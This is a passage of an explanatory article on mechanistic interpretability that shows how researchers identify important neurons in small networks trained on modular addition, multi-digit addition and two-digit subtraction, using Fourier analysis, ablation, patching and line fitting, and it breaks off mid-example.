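# How to identify the important neurons in small neural networks trained on arithmetic

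## What a neuron does in a small arithmetic network, and what "important" can mean

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability examine a trained neural network's internal numbers to try to work out what it computes. Some of their most complete results come from very small networks trained to do arithmetic. Two common tasks are subtracting one two-digit number from another, and modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number $p$ (on a clock face $p$ is 12, so 9 + 5 = 2). These networks typically have a few hundred neurons in their hidden layer. Researchers want to find out which neurons matter for a given part of the answer, and what function of the inputs each one computes.

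Arithmetic suits this purpose because every question has a known answer and the list of possible questions is short. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used addition modulo 113, which allows 113 × 113 = 12,769 input pairs. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, used $p$ = 23, which allows 529. Researchers can run all of these pairs through the network, so a claim about a neuron can cover every possible input. This soon becomes impractical as numbers get longer. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) studies multi-digit arithmetic, where pairs of five-digit numbers alone come to ten billion. The small scale also has drawbacks. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis took a lot of manual effort and that their measures apply only to small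 networks on one particular task.

### From an input to a prediction

The simpler of the two usual designs has one hidden layer. (He and colleagues call theirs a two-layer network, counting the layers of weights.) It has 512 neurons, and each neuron $m$ comes with two lists of 23 numbers. The input list $\theta_m$ has one entry for every number that could come in, and the output list $\xi_m$ has one entry for every possible answer. Given the inputs $x$ and $y$, the network looks up $\theta_m[x]$ and $\theta_m[y]$ and adds them. That sum is the neuron's pre-activation. The function ReLU then replaces it with zero if it is negative and leaves it alone otherwise, and the result is the neuron's activation. Finally the network multiplies each output list by its neuron's activation and adds everything up:

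$$\text{logits}(x,y)=\sum_{m=1}^{512}\xi_m\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(\theta_m[x]+\theta_m[y])$$

The 23 totals are the logits, one score per possible answer, and the network predicts the answer with the highest logit. For example, the inputs 15 and 12 sum to 4 modulo 23. If a neuron has $\theta_m[15]=0.8$ and $\theta_m[12]=-0.3$, its pre-activation is 0.5, which ReLU leaves unchanged, and the neuron adds $0.5\,\xi_m[4]$ to the logit for the answer 4. If $\theta_m[12]$ were −0.9, the pre-activation would be −0.1, ReLU would set it to zero, and the neuron would add nothing to any logit.

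A one-layer transformer has the same kind of neuron, but more computation comes before it. The transformer that Nanda and colleagues trained reads three tokens, the units of its input: $a$, $b$ and an equals sign. An embedding matrix turns each token into a list of 128 numbers, and the network adds a second list to it to mark the token's position. Four attention heads then carry information from the positions of $a$ and $b$ to the position of the equals sign, in proportions that depend on $a$ and $b$. Each of 512 neurons computes a weighted sum of the resulting 128 numbers, called its pre-activation, and applies ReLU as before.

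Two more matrices, $W_{out}$ and $W_U$, lead from the activations to the 113 logits. Nothing nonlinear comes between them, so they combine into a single matrix $W_L=W_UW_{out}$, the neuron-logit map, with 113 rows and 512 columns. Each column belongs to one neuron and lists how much a unit of its activation raises or lowers each logit. (In the simpler network, the columns are the lists $\xi_m$.) The transformer also has a skip connection, which carries the 128 numbers past the neurons towards the logits, but Nanda and colleagues found that their network made little use of it. So $W_L$ times the activations gives the logits to a good approximation.

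Accuracy and loss both measure how well a network does. Accuracy is the share of inputs on which the right answer has the highest logit. Loss is a finer measure, computed from probabilities. The softmax function produces these by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so that they sum to one. The loss on an input is minus the natural logarithm of the right answer's probability. A network that spread its probability evenly over 113 answers would have a loss of ln 113, about 4.7. The finished network of Nanda and colleagues had a test loss of $2.4\cdot10^{-7}$, so the wrong answers together received about a quarter of a millionth of the probability. Even in that range, loss can change a good deal while accuracy stays at 100%.

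### Three neurons that compute |a − b|

A network small enough to build by hand makes the vocabulary concrete. Let $a$ and $b$ be digits from 0 to 9, so that there are 100 input pairs, and let the desired output be the absolute difference $|a-b|$. Three neurons do it, with the output $h_1+h_2+h_3-5$:

| Neuron | Pre-activation | Pre-activation at a = 3, b = 7 | Activation at a = 3, b = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
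| h1 | a − b | −4 | 0 |
| h2 | b − a | 4 | 4 |
| h3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

For 3 and 7 the output is 0 + 4 + 5 − 5 = 4. Swap the digits and $h_1$ takes over from $h_2$; make them equal and both are zero. (This network outputs the answer itself as a single number, where the trained ones give a logit to each candidate answer.)

The pre-activations of $h_1$ and $h_2$ change linearly with $a-b$, so these are linear neurons. ReLU makes them useful by adding the bend at $a=b$ that an absolute value needs. Neuron $h_3$ is a constant neuron because it has zero weight on both inputs and a bias (a fixed added number) of 5. The −5 at the output cancels it exactly, which causes trouble when somebody ablates $h_3$. Trained networks have many neurons whose pre-activation hardly changes from input to input, and these are called near-constant neurons.

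Trained networks also contain a kind of neuron unlike these three. *2 digit subtraction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, examines a one-layer transformer that has to output the absolute difference of two-digit numbers. Some of its activations vary linearly, much like $h_1$ and $h_2$. Others oscillate as $a$ and $b$ increase, and the network sums these oscillations so that the result depends only on the absolute difference.

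### Describing a wave, and measuring a fit

The standard tool for oscillations is the discrete Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of $n$ numbers as a constant plus waves that complete a whole number of cycles over the list. That whole number, $k$, is the wave's frequency. Take the list 3, 2, −1, 0, at positions $j$ = 0, 1, 2, 3. Its average is 1. To find how much of the cosine of frequency 1 it contains, multiply each entry by $\cos(2\pi j/4)$, which runs 1, 0, −1, 0, add up, and multiply by $2/n$:

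$$\tfrac{2}{4}\,(3\cdot1+2\cdot0+(-1)\cdot(-1)+0\cdot0)=2$$

The same recipe with the sine (0, 1, 0, −1) gives 1. The only other wave that fits on four points alternates 1, −1, 1, −1, and the list contains none of it. So the list equals $1+2\cos(2\pi j/4)+\sin(2\pi j/4)$, and all its variation is at one frequency. A cosine and a sine of the same frequency always add up to one shifted cosine. Its height here is $\sqrt5$, and the size of its shift is called the phase. For an odd $p$ there are $(p-1)/2$ frequencies, which is 11 for $p$ = 23 and 56 for $p$ = 113. A neuron in an addition network depends on two inputs, so researchers apply the transform along $a$ and then along $b$.

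Real neurons never match a formula exactly, and the fraction of variance explained, also written $R^2$, measures how close they come:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum(\text{value}-\text{fitted value})^2}{\sum(\text{value}-\text{average})^2}$$

Suppose we fit the list above with only the constant and the cosine. The fitted values are 3, 1, −1, 1. The errors are 0, 1, 0, −1, and their squares sum to 2. The squared distances from the average sum to 4 + 1 + 4 + 1 = 10, so the fit explains 1 − 2/10 = 80% of the variance. Adding the sine raises this to 100%. For a neuron that never varies, like $h_3$, the squared distances from the average sum to zero, so the fraction of variance explained is undefined.

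Fitting the pre-activation gives a very different result from fitting the activation. Over the 100 digit pairs, the best straight line in $a-b$ explains all of the variance in $h_1$'s pre-activation but only about 75% in its activation, because ReLU introduces a bend.

### Modular addition with sines and cosines

Small transformers do modular addition by treating numbers as angles. In the method Nanda and colleagues reconstructed in 2023, the embedding turns $a$ and $b$ into $\cos(wa)$, $\sin(wa)$, $\cos(wb)$ and $\sin(wb)$, where $w=2\pi k/p$ for a handful of key frequencies $k$. The attention heads and neurons multiply these together to form $\cos(w(a+b))$ and $\sin(w(a+b))$, using the angle-addition identities. For each candidate answer $c$, the neuron-logit map then combines the two into $\cos(w(a+b-c))$. This equals 1, the highest value a cosine can take, when $c$ is the right answer,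 even if $a+b$ has passed $p$, because subtracting $p$ from the sum changes the angle by $k$ full turns. The network adds up the cosines for its key frequencies, and the total peaks at the right $c$.

A single frequency would separate the answers poorly. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates the problem with a circle on which the right answer's neighbours also get high scores. Figures from Nanda and colleagues for $p$ = 113 show how extra frequencies help. At $k$ = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, against 1 for the right answer. At $k$ = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so its total over the two frequencies is about 0.01, against 2 for the right answer. An answer wrong by 16 still totals 1.96, and lowering that total takes a third frequency. Their main network had five key frequencies, and four others trained from different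 random starting weights had three or four each.

In the one-hidden-layer network it is easier to see what a single neuron adds. He and colleagues found that the input list of each neuron is a cosine of one frequency with some phase $\phi$, so its pre-activation is proportional to $\cos(wx+\phi)+\cos(wy+\phi)$. A sum like that contains no wave in $x+y$; the nonlinear function has to create one. The algebra is simplest if one squares the pre-activation in place of applying ReLU, a swap that leaves the trained network's accuracy at 100%. (Passing the pre-activation through unchanged cuts accuracy to 4.1%, about what blind guessing among 23 answers would give.) After squaring, the neuron's contribution to the logit of answer $j$ is proportional to

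$$\cos^2\!\left(\tfrac{w(x-y)}{2}\right)\left[\cos(w(x+y-j))+2\cos(wj+2\phi)+\cos(w(x+y+j)+4\phi)\right]$$

The first term in the brackets is the useful one. The other two are noise that depends on the phase, so they cancel when many neurons of the same frequency have phases spread evenly around the circle. The factor in front does not cancel. He and colleagues prove that, in an idealised network with every frequency equally represented, this factor leaves false peaks at $2x$ and $2y$, each half as high as the true one. For 15 + 12 modulo 23, the true peak is at 4 and the false ones are at 7 and 1.

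Later work has revised parts of the 2023 picture. Researchers described two variants of the method. In the "clock", the network adds the angles before the neurons, while in the "pizza" it averages the two points on the circle. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that both are versions of one abstract algorithm, whose neurons all approximate a cosine in $a$ plus a cosine in $b$ with matching output weights. They also found that the number of frequencies depends on the network's design. It grows roughly with the logarithm of $p$ in transformers and other networks with trainable embeddings, but a network with a single hidden layer and no trainable embeddings ends up using every available frequency, as the $p$ = 23 network does with its 11.

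### Four things "important" can mean

A researcher who calls a neuron important may mean that its values follow a recognisable function of the inputs. For instance, *Assign and Add* (2026) plots the pre-activation of neuron 70 over all pairs of operands and finds a near-perfect match with a theoretical wave of frequency 11. This is good evidence about what the neuron computes, but it does not show whether the network uses the result, since a neuron can match a wave perfectly and still have tiny entries in the neuron-logit map.

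The claim may instead be that the network fails without the neuron, which makes the neuron necessary. The usual check is ablation, which means overwriting the neuron's activation on every input, with zero (zero ablation) or with its average (mean ablation), and measuring the network again. Doing this to a chosen set of neurons is a removal test. Often a group of neurons is necessary even though no single member is. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a ReLU network whose neurons are cosines with random phases gets modular addition right with a probability that tends to 1 as the number of neurons $D$ grows. One neuron can change a logit by at most $2/D$, while the gap between right and wrong answers does not shrink with $D$. So in a wide enough network of this kind, no single neuron is necessary, although the neurons together produce the whole output.

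Sufficiency is the reverse claim, that the neuron and a few others are enough to produce the behaviour. A keep-only test checks this by ablating everything outside the chosen set. The necessary parts and the sufficient parts can differ, as *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) shows with a toy example. Patching means copying an activation from a run on one input into a run on another. In an imagined circuit for the phrase "Nobel Peace Prize", spoiling any one of three components (the word embeddings, an attention head or a later neuron) breaks the behaviour, so all three are necessary. Only the later neuron repairs the behaviour when restored alone, because its value already contains what the other two contributed.

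The remaining sense is a large effect on the logits, measured by the size of a neuron's activation times its column of the neuron-logit map. This measure can mislead. In the hand-built network, $h_3$ adds 5 to the output on every input, while $h_1$ adds 1.65 on average, yet $h_3$ carries no information about $a$ or $b$. In a network with logits, a constant neuron that raised all of them equally would not change any probability. It is usually better to measure how much a neuron's effect varies across inputs and differs between logits than to measure its raw size.

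Each of the four claims is incomplete until one specifies an output, a set of inputs and a measure. Neuron $h_1$ is enough to tell whether $a$ exceeds $b$, since it is positive exactly when that is true, but it is not enough to compute the absolute difference. On the 55 pairs of digits where $a$ is no larger than $b$, $h_1$ is always zero, so deleting it would change nothing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says that any patching experiment needs, among other things, two inputs to compare, a place in the network to intervene and a single numerical measure. It adds that the difference between two logits is often more informative than one raw probability. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) warns that different choices of what replaces the original activation can also pick out different components in the same network on the same task.

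Whether a component counts as important can depend on the measure. When Nanda and colleagues set the skip connection around their neurons to zero, accuracy did not change, but the loss nearly quadrupled, from $2.4\cdot10^{-7}$ to $9.12\cdot10^{-7}$. They ignored the skip connection, which was reasonable because both losses are tiny, but someone trying to explain the remaining loss would have had to keep it.

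## Choosing which part of the task to explain: the example of carrying the one

To add 152 and 263 by hand, you add the digits in each column and carry a one from the tens into the hundreds, because 5 + 6 is more than 9. A network trained on such sums has to do both, and the neurons that matter for carrying may be irrelevant to adding the digits. Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, ablated about two thirds of the neurons in one layer of a small transformer. The network could no longer carry at all, but it still correctly answered every sum without a carry.

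### Five classes of sum

Kruthoff's networks add two numbers of up to three digits whose total is below 1,000. Each digit is a separate token, and three equals signs follow the question. The main networks are encoder-only, which means they process all the tokens together and give the whole answer at once. The hundreds digit appears at the first equals sign, the tens digit at the second and the units digit at the third. These networks have two layers, each with two attention heads followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron, the usual name for a transformer's block of neurons) of 128 neurons. Kruthoff trained six of these networks from different random starting weights, and all six reached perfect accuracy.

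There are 500,500 possible sums, and they fall into five classes according to where a carry occurs:

| Class | Number of sums | Example | Answer with the carries left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 166,375 | 123 + 456 = 579 | 579 |
| Carry into the hundreds only | 111,375 | 152 + 263 = 415 | 315 |
| Carry into the tens only | 111,375 | 127 + 235 = 362 | 352 |
| Separate carries into both | 91,125 | 167 + 258 = 425 | 315 |
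| Cascade | 20,250 | 147 + 255 = 402 | 392 |

In a cascade the two tens digits sum to exactly 9, so they produce a carry only because they receive one from the units.

### Removing the whole layer

Kruthoff set the output of the second layer's MLP to zero and measured accuracy separately for each class and each digit of the answer. These are some of the results, averaged over the six networks:

| Class | Digit of the answer | Accuracy | Corrected accuracy |
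|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | hundreds | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Carry into the hundreds only | hundreds | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| Carry into the hundreds only | tens | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Carry into the tens only | tens | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Cascade | tens | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Accuracy collapses for the digits that should receive a carry and stays high for the others. The last column, corrected accuracy, gives the share of digits that were off by exactly one. For the classes with a carry, Kruthoff added one to each digit that the ablated network gave and checked it against the right answer again, which counts the digits that were one too low. (In a cascade the right tens digit is 0 and the ablated network gives 9, so 9 + 1 has to count as 0.) For sums without a carry, Kruthoff subtracted one instead, which counts the digits that were one too high. Accuracy and corrected accuracy add up to 1 in every row above, so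 practically every digit was either right or off by exactly one.

This pattern would be very hard to see without the division into classes. If we weight each class by its size, the ablated networks get the hundreds digit right about 56% of the time, which would also be consistent with a layer that contributes a little to every part of the task.

The direction of the error also helps distinguish the MLP's role from that of the attention heads just before it. In each network, one of the second layer's two heads mattered more than the other. When Kruthoff ablated that head, digits that should receive a carry stayed correct, but other digits often came out one too high. In sums without a carry, this happened to 48% of hundreds digits and 69% of tens digits, with large differences between the six networks. Kruthoff concludes that this head helps decide whether a carry is due, and that the MLP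 then adds the one.

In sums without a carry, removing the MLP made 10% of hundreds digits too high, which shouldn't happen if the MLP only adds carried ones. So some of the layer's 128 neurons probably do something else as well, or the rest of the network depends on their usual output. That is a reason to look for a smaller set of neurons.

### Selecting the neurons that carry

Kruthoff's criterion compares a neuron's activation across classes. It works like this:

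1. Run the network on sums from every class and record the activation of each neuron in the final MLP.
2. For each neuron, compare its activation on sums without a carry, $z_{NC}$, with its activation $z_i$ on each of the four classes $i$ that have one.
3. Select the neuron if $z_i>z_{NC}$ for at least one of the four.
4. Set the activations of all selected neurons to zero and measure accuracy and corrected accuracy again, class by class.

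The natural way to get one number per class is to average. A neuron that averages 0.2 on sums without a carry and 0.1, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 on the other classes is selected because of the 0.9. A neuron that averages 0.6 without a carry and at most 0.5 on the other classes is not selected.

In the network that Kruthoff examined most closely, the criterion selected about 86 of the 128 neurons. Ablating them reduced accuracy to 0 wherever a carry was needed and left it at 1 everywhere else. Where a carry was needed, the corrected accuracy was 1. These results are cleaner than the average results from removing the whole layer.

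The ablation is convincing, but the selection rule on its own is very lenient. If a neuron had nothing to do with carrying and its five averages came in random order, the average for sums without a carry would be the highest one time in five, so the neuron would pass four times in five. At that rate, the rule would select about 102 of 128 unrelated neurons, more than the 86 it did select. The rule also sets no minimum difference between the averages. Sums with a carry contain larger digits on average, so a neuron that simply responds to large digits would pass too. Kruthoff established that the 86 neurons, as a group, are necessary for carrying. Some of them may play no part in it, and ablating a much smaller group might be enough to break the carry.

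There is also an alternative that starts from the weights. The weights into the layer form a matrix $W$ with one row per neuron, and a singular value decomposition splits this matrix into simple pieces, the largest first:

$$W=\sigma_1u_1v_1^{\top}+\sigma_2u_2v_2^{\top}+\dots$$

Here each $\sigma$ is the size of a piece, and each $u$ and $v$ is a list of numbers. When the layer receives a list $x$, the first piece computes the number $v_1\cdot x$ and adds $\sigma_1u_1[m]$ times that number to the pre-activation of neuron $m$. If $v_1\cdot x$ is high when a carry is due, neurons with a large positive $u_1[m]$ will tend to be active on those sums, and neurons with a negative $u_1[m]$ will tend not to be.

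Kruthoff plotted the neurons by their entries in $u_1$ and $u_2$ and marked which ones were active for each class and digit. Neurons that were active when a carry was due lay towards one end of the first axis, and those active without a carry lay towards the other. Kruthoff therefore treats a neuron's position on that axis as a measure of its importance for carrying. This improves on the activation criterion by giving a graded score instead of a yes or no. But the decomposition alone doesn't show what the first axis represents. Kruthoff needed the five classes to identify it as a carry signal, and in another network the largest piece could represent something else.

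### The same criterion in other networks

Kruthoff repeated the selection by activation in networks trained with other settings. Digits that needed no carry stayed right in all the networks listed here, but the damage to carrying varied:

| Network | Neurons in the final MLP | Neurons ablated | Accuracy afterwards where a carry is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main network (train/test split 0.3) | 128 | about 86 | 0 |
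| Train/test split 0.1 | 128 | about 64 | 0.57 |
| Train/test split 0.2, stronger weight decay | 512 | about 282 | 0.03 to 0.23 |
| Decoder-only | 128 | about 92 | 0 to 0.27 |

(Weight decay is a pull towards zero on all weights during training. A decoder-only network gives its answer one digit at a time and can look only at earlier tokens.)

The result in the second row is the weakest. The network still carried correctly 57% of the time and left out the one in the other 43%, so the neurons selected using the criterion take part in carrying, but other neurons could still carry without them. In the network with 512 neurons, the tens digit in sums with separate carries was right 23% of the time and one too low 67% of the time. In the remaining 10%, it was wrong in a way that a missing carry doesn't explain.

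The criterion was most useful where removing the whole layer was too crude. With 1,024 neurons in the MLP, full ablation damaged every class of sum in most runs, but Kruthoff still found about 650 neurons specific to carrying. In six networks trained without weight decay, full ablation worked in only one, but selecting neurons first worked in the other five.

A three-layer network shows why it is worth checking every class. Removing its final MLP mostly had the familiar effect, and the hundreds digit in cascades was right only 19% of the time. But the tens digit in cascades, which also needs a carry, was right 99% of the time, so some other part of the network must handle that case.

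### Why a predicted error is better evidence than lost accuracy

Accuracy can fall for many reasons. The ablated neurons may compute the carry, or zeroing them may disrupt a later step unrelated to carrying. A specific error rules out most of these explanations. If an ablation simply scrambled the digit, about one error in nine would be one too low, because a wrong digit can take nine values. In sums with a carry into the hundreds only, essentially all the wrong hundreds digits were one too low.

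The ablated networks gave digits that were too low where a carry was due, and mostly correct digits where it wasn't. Confusion between neighbouring digits probably doesn't explain this pattern. Kruthoff's plots of the network's internal numbers show the digits in rough numerical order, so slight damage might produce errors of one even if carrying were intact, but those errors should go in both directions and turn up in every class.

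A good account of a mechanism can also predict the mistakes of an intact network. In *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) studied a one-layer transformer that adds five-digit numbers. They concluded that it computes a typical digit of the answer from that digit's column and the two columns to its right. If so, the network should miss a carry that starts further to the right. It did have a high loss on sums like 445 + 555, where the carry passes through two columns whose digits add up to 9, but not on 45 + 55, where it passes through one.

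Their ablations also show how much the results depend on the choice of output. This network writes its answer from left to right and computes each digit at a different token position. Quirke and Barez ablated all the attention heads at one position at a time. At the position that produces the hundreds digit, 72 of the failures had only that digit wrong, while the next most common error pattern occurred four times. The same attention heads run at every position, so a claim that a head is important must specify the digit. It must also specify the kind of sum. On sums without a carry, mean-ablating one of the three heads raised the loss from 0.05 to 3.7, while mean-ablating either of the others raised it only to 0.08. These figures don't show how much the other two heads matter when there is a carry.

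Quirke and Barez later wrote *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* with Clement Neo. A later revision of the 2024 paper covers 46 small networks, 29 of which make fewer than ten mistakes in a million questions. It analyzes units larger than neurons, called "nodes", each of which is one attention head or one whole MLP at one token position. For each sub-task, such as adding two digits without a carry, the researchers first worked out where a suitable node could be and which digits it should attend to. They then ablated each candidate to check that this had the effect they had predicted.

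In four of the networks they ran a sharper test by patching, which meant replacing the activations that should hold the carry in one question with those from another. If their account was right, this should change only the digit that depends on the carry when the two questions had different carries, and change nothing when the carries were the same. Both predictions held. This result is stronger than Kruthoff's in one way, because the experiment changes the value of the carry and leaves the mechanism for using it in place. But the experiment treats an MLP as a single unit, so it doesn't identify individual neurons.

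In networks that both add and subtract, a node's importance also depends on the class of question. In one of these networks, 96 nodes matter for at least one class. Addition uses 61 of them, subtraction with a positive answer uses 70, and subtraction with a negative answer uses 53. These counts add up to more than 96 because many nodes are used for two or three classes.

Looking at each output separately also exposed a gap in the researchers' map of a six-digit network of this kind. In a keep-only test, they mean-ablated every node outside the map. The network still gave the right sign every time, and it kept 89% of its original accuracy on addition, but only about 50% on subtractions with a positive answer and 37% on those with a negative answer. The map lacked about ten attention heads that pass on the borrow, which is the counterpart in subtraction of a carry. Each of these heads had looked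 unimportant when the researchers ablated it alone, because the others could compensate for its loss. Restoring them as a group brought accuracy on subtraction back to at least 94%.

In the paper's five-digit addition network, keeping 48 of 152 nodes preserved 94% of the original accuracy, while keeping 48 random nodes as a control preserved none of it. A similar control would be worth running for Kruthoff's 86 neurons, by ablating 86 random neurons from the same network and measuring how much of the carrying survives.

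### A procedure

The steps below apply to any small arithmetic network. The example network subtracts two-digit numbers and writes the answer digit by digit, and the aim is to find the neurons responsible for borrowing.

1. **Name the output token.** Borrowing from the tens changes the tens digit, so that is the output to explain. In other networks the choice may be between different kinds of output. The transformer in *2 digit subtraction*, for instance, predicts a sign and an absolute difference, and different neurons may matter for each.
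2. **Divide the inputs into classes that differ in the sub-task and in as little else as possible.** 52 − 17 needs a borrow and 57 − 12 does not, although the two questions contain the same four digits. Pairs like this prevent a neuron from passing merely because it responds to large digits.
3. **Choose the measure.** Accuracy for each digit and class is a good start, together with a corrected accuracy that counts the expected error. If accuracy stays at 100%, use the loss.
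4. **Write down the expected error before ablating anything.** Without the borrow, 52 − 17 should come out as 45 in place of 35, because the tens digit is one too high, and 57 − 12 should still give 45. If the tens digit takes some other wrong value, or if 57 − 12 goes wrong too, then the chosen neurons do something other than borrowing, or something in addition to it.

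## Fitting a line to find linear neurons, and sorting out near-constant ones

After choosing an output to explain, a researcher needs to find the neurons that produce it. Linear neurons are the easiest to recognise. The two-digit subtraction transformer has many of them, and they account for nearly all of its prediction of whether the answer is positive or negative. *How does a toy 2 digit subtraction transformer predict the difference?* (Anders, 2023) explains how this network gets the number in its answer. A companion study, published on 19 December 2023, explains how it gets the sign. In that study, Anders picked out neurons by fitting a straight line to each one and looking at the slope.

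### How the network predicts a sign

The network reads $a$, a minus sign, $b$ and an equals sign, each as one token. Both numbers run from 0 to 99. At the equals sign the network predicts plus or minus, and at the next position it predicts the absolute difference, so 46 − 16 gives "+" and then "30". Zero counts as positive, so plus is correct for 5,050 of the 10,000 possible questions, or 50.5%. The network is a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 ReLU neurons. It gets the sign right 98.5% of the time, with a loss of 0.068.

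Anders started from the logits and worked backwards. When $a$ is larger than $b$, the plus logit stays at about 20 and the minus logit at about 0. As $b$ grows beyond $a$, the plus logit falls in a straight line and the minus logit rises by about the same amount. As a rough formula, with $m$ a positive slope and $\beta_+$ and $\beta_-$ the resting levels of the two logits:

$$\ell_+\approx\begin{cases}\beta_+ & a\ge b\\ \beta_+-m(b-a) & a<b\end{cases}\qquad \ell_-\approx\begin{cases}\beta_- & a\ge b\\ \beta_-+m(b-a) & a<b\end{cases}$$

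So the network outputs plus by default, and switches to minus only when it detects a negative answer. The task doesn't require this solution. An absolute value needs a bend, but the sign doesn't, because two logits that moved in opposite directions along straight lines, all the way from 0 − 99 to 99 − 0, would separate positive from negative answers just as well. Anders therefore had to discover the flat half from this network's logits.

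The neuron-logit map is consistent with this. It has one row of 512 numbers for the plus logit and another for the minus logit, and Anders measured the angle between the two rows as about $0.83\pi$, or 149 degrees. At 180 degrees they would point in exactly opposite directions. A neuron that raises one of these logits will therefore usually lower the other.

To see the default on its own, Anders set the embeddings of $a$ and $b$ to zero, which removes all information about the two numbers. The plus logit was then 18.6 and the minus logit 6.21, so the network always answered plus and was right 50.5% of the time. Its loss rose by a factor of about 100, which is consistent with the logits. The gap of 12.39 between them gives a loss of about 12.4 on the 49.5% of questions where minus is right, which averages to 6.1 over all questions, or 90 times the original 0.068.

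The rough formula can't be exactly right with those two levels, though. The minus logit overtakes the plus logit only when $2m(b-a)$ exceeds 12.39. To get 50 − 51 right, the network would need $m$ above 6.2, and on 0 − 99 the plus logit would then be about −595, which is hard to believe given a resting level of about 20. A gentler slope would be enough if the logits began to move before $b$ reached $a$. The one neuron that Anders gives full numbers for behaves this way.

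### Neuron 17

Anders fitted the same function to the pre-activation of every neuron $i$ at the equals sign:

$$n_i(a,b)\approx c_1(a-b)+c_2$$

The fit chooses $c_1$ and $c_2$ to make the squared errors as small as possible. Over all 10,000 pairs $a-b$ averages zero, so the solution is short enough to write down:

$$c_2=\text{average of }n_i,\qquad c_1=\frac{\sum (a-b)\,n_i(a,b)}{\sum (a-b)^2}$$

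For neuron 17, $c_1$ is −0.024 and $c_2$ is 0.126. These are the values of its fitted line:

| Question | a − b | Pre-activation on the line | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 − 99 | −99 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 20 − 60 | −40 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 50 − 51 | −1 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 50 − 50 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 60 − 50 | 10 | −0.11 | 0 |
| 99 − 0 | 99 | −2.25 | 0 |

The line crosses zero at $a-b=0.126/0.024$, a little above 5. Below that point ReLU lets the slope through, and above it ReLU outputs zero. That is where the flat half of the logits comes from. Because the crossing is at 5 and not at 0, the neuron is already slightly active on questions like 53 − 50, so it has started to move the logits before the right answer changes. If other neurons cross zero on the same side, or further out, that would explain how the network copes with small negative differences. (Anders gives the crossing for only this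 one neuron, so this is an inference.)

The subtraction itself happens before the neurons, in the attention heads. Head 2 attends only to $a$ and head 1 only to $b$. Head 3 gives about 0.6 of its attention to $a$ and 0.1 to $b$, head 0 does the reverse, and both spread the remainder over the minus sign and the equals sign. When a head attends to a number, it changes neuron 17's pre-activation by an amount that is roughly linear in that number. Heads 0 and 1 have slopes of one sign, and heads 2 and 3 have slopes of the other. Write $m_1$ for the slope of head 1 and $m_0$ for the slope of head 0, and suppose that heads 2 and 3 have exactly the opposite slopes, $-m_1$ and $-m_0$. Leaving out constants, the four contributions add up to

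$$m_1b-m_1a+m_0(0.6b+0.1a)-m_0(0.6a+0.1b)=(m_1+0.5m_0)(b-a)$$

So the neuron receives a multiple of $b-a$ although no single head computes a difference.

Anders measured how linear these contributions were. For neuron 17, a line explained 68%, 97%, 89% and 53% of the variance in the contributions from heads 0 to 3, respectively. For neuron 22, which is periodic, a line explained less than 5% for every head. These percentages may be inaccurate because Anders later found a subtle bug in the calculation of the per-head contributions. After the correction, neuron 17 was still basically linear, with small oscillations. The bug doesn't affect $c_1$ and $c_2$, because Anders fitted those to the pre-activations themselves.

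### The slope rule and its tests

Anders called a neuron important for the sign if $|c_1|$ was above 0.001. Of the 512 neurons, 270 passed. Three tests followed:

| Test | Kind | Loss on the sign | Accuracy on the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact network | – | 0.068 | 98.5% |
| Set the 270 selected neurons to zero | removal | 3.79 | 12.7% |
| Set the other 242 neurons to zero | keep-only | 0.069 | 98.53% |
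| Replace all 512 pre-activations with their fitted lines | replacement | 0.080 | 97.93% |

In the keep-only test, removing 242 neurons lowered accuracy from the intact network's 98.55% by only 0.02 percentage points, or two questions in 10,000. The network therefore doesn't need those neurons to determine the sign. Many of them are periodic, and Anders suggests that they help to produce the number.

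The replacement test gives the best evidence about the algorithm. It doesn't depend on the threshold, because it replaces every neuron's pre-activation with its own fitted line, even for neurons that failed the slope rule. ReLU then acts on the line as usual. This removes every oscillation in the layer, including those in the many neurons where Anders saw both a slope and a wave. Accuracy still drops by only about 0.6 percentage points, so the oscillations matter very little for this output.

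The removal test is harder to interpret. It shows that the network depends on something in the 270 neurons, but an accuracy of 12.7% is suspiciously low. With no information about $a$ and $b$, the network still scored 50.5% by always answering plus, and it is unclear why it did so much worse with 242 of its neurons still working. Although it was wrong more often than in the test without token information, its loss was lower (3.79 against roughly 6), so its errors were less extreme.

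A likely reason is that setting a neuron to zero removes its average contribution along with the part that varies. If neuron 17 followed its line exactly, its average activation would be 0.47, and the network's other weights have adjusted to that constant input. Removing it from 270 neurons at once could shift the logits a lot. The shift probably involves more than the plus and minus logits. If the remaining neurons carry no information about the sign, a constant shift between those two logits would make the network always give the same sign, which would be right on either 49.5% or 50.5% of questions. To reach 12.7%, the network must either pick the wrong sign systematically or predict something that isn't a sign. The second is quite possible, because the same neurons also feed the logits of the 100 number tokens, and one of those may have become the highest. This is an inference, as Anders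 did not report which tokens the damaged network predicted. Mean ablation, which keeps the average contribution, would be a fairer test of whether the network needs the slopes.

### Is 0.001 a good threshold?

Anders chose the threshold because it corresponds to a change in pre-activation on the order of 0.1. Since $a-b$ runs from −99 to 99, a neuron with a slope of 0.001 changes by 0.2 over the full range. Neuron 17 changes by 4.75, so a rule that accepts both is very permissive.

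It also accepts neurons that nobody would call linear. Take a neuron whose pre-activation is

$$0.0011\,(a-b)+\cos(wa)+\cos(wb)$$

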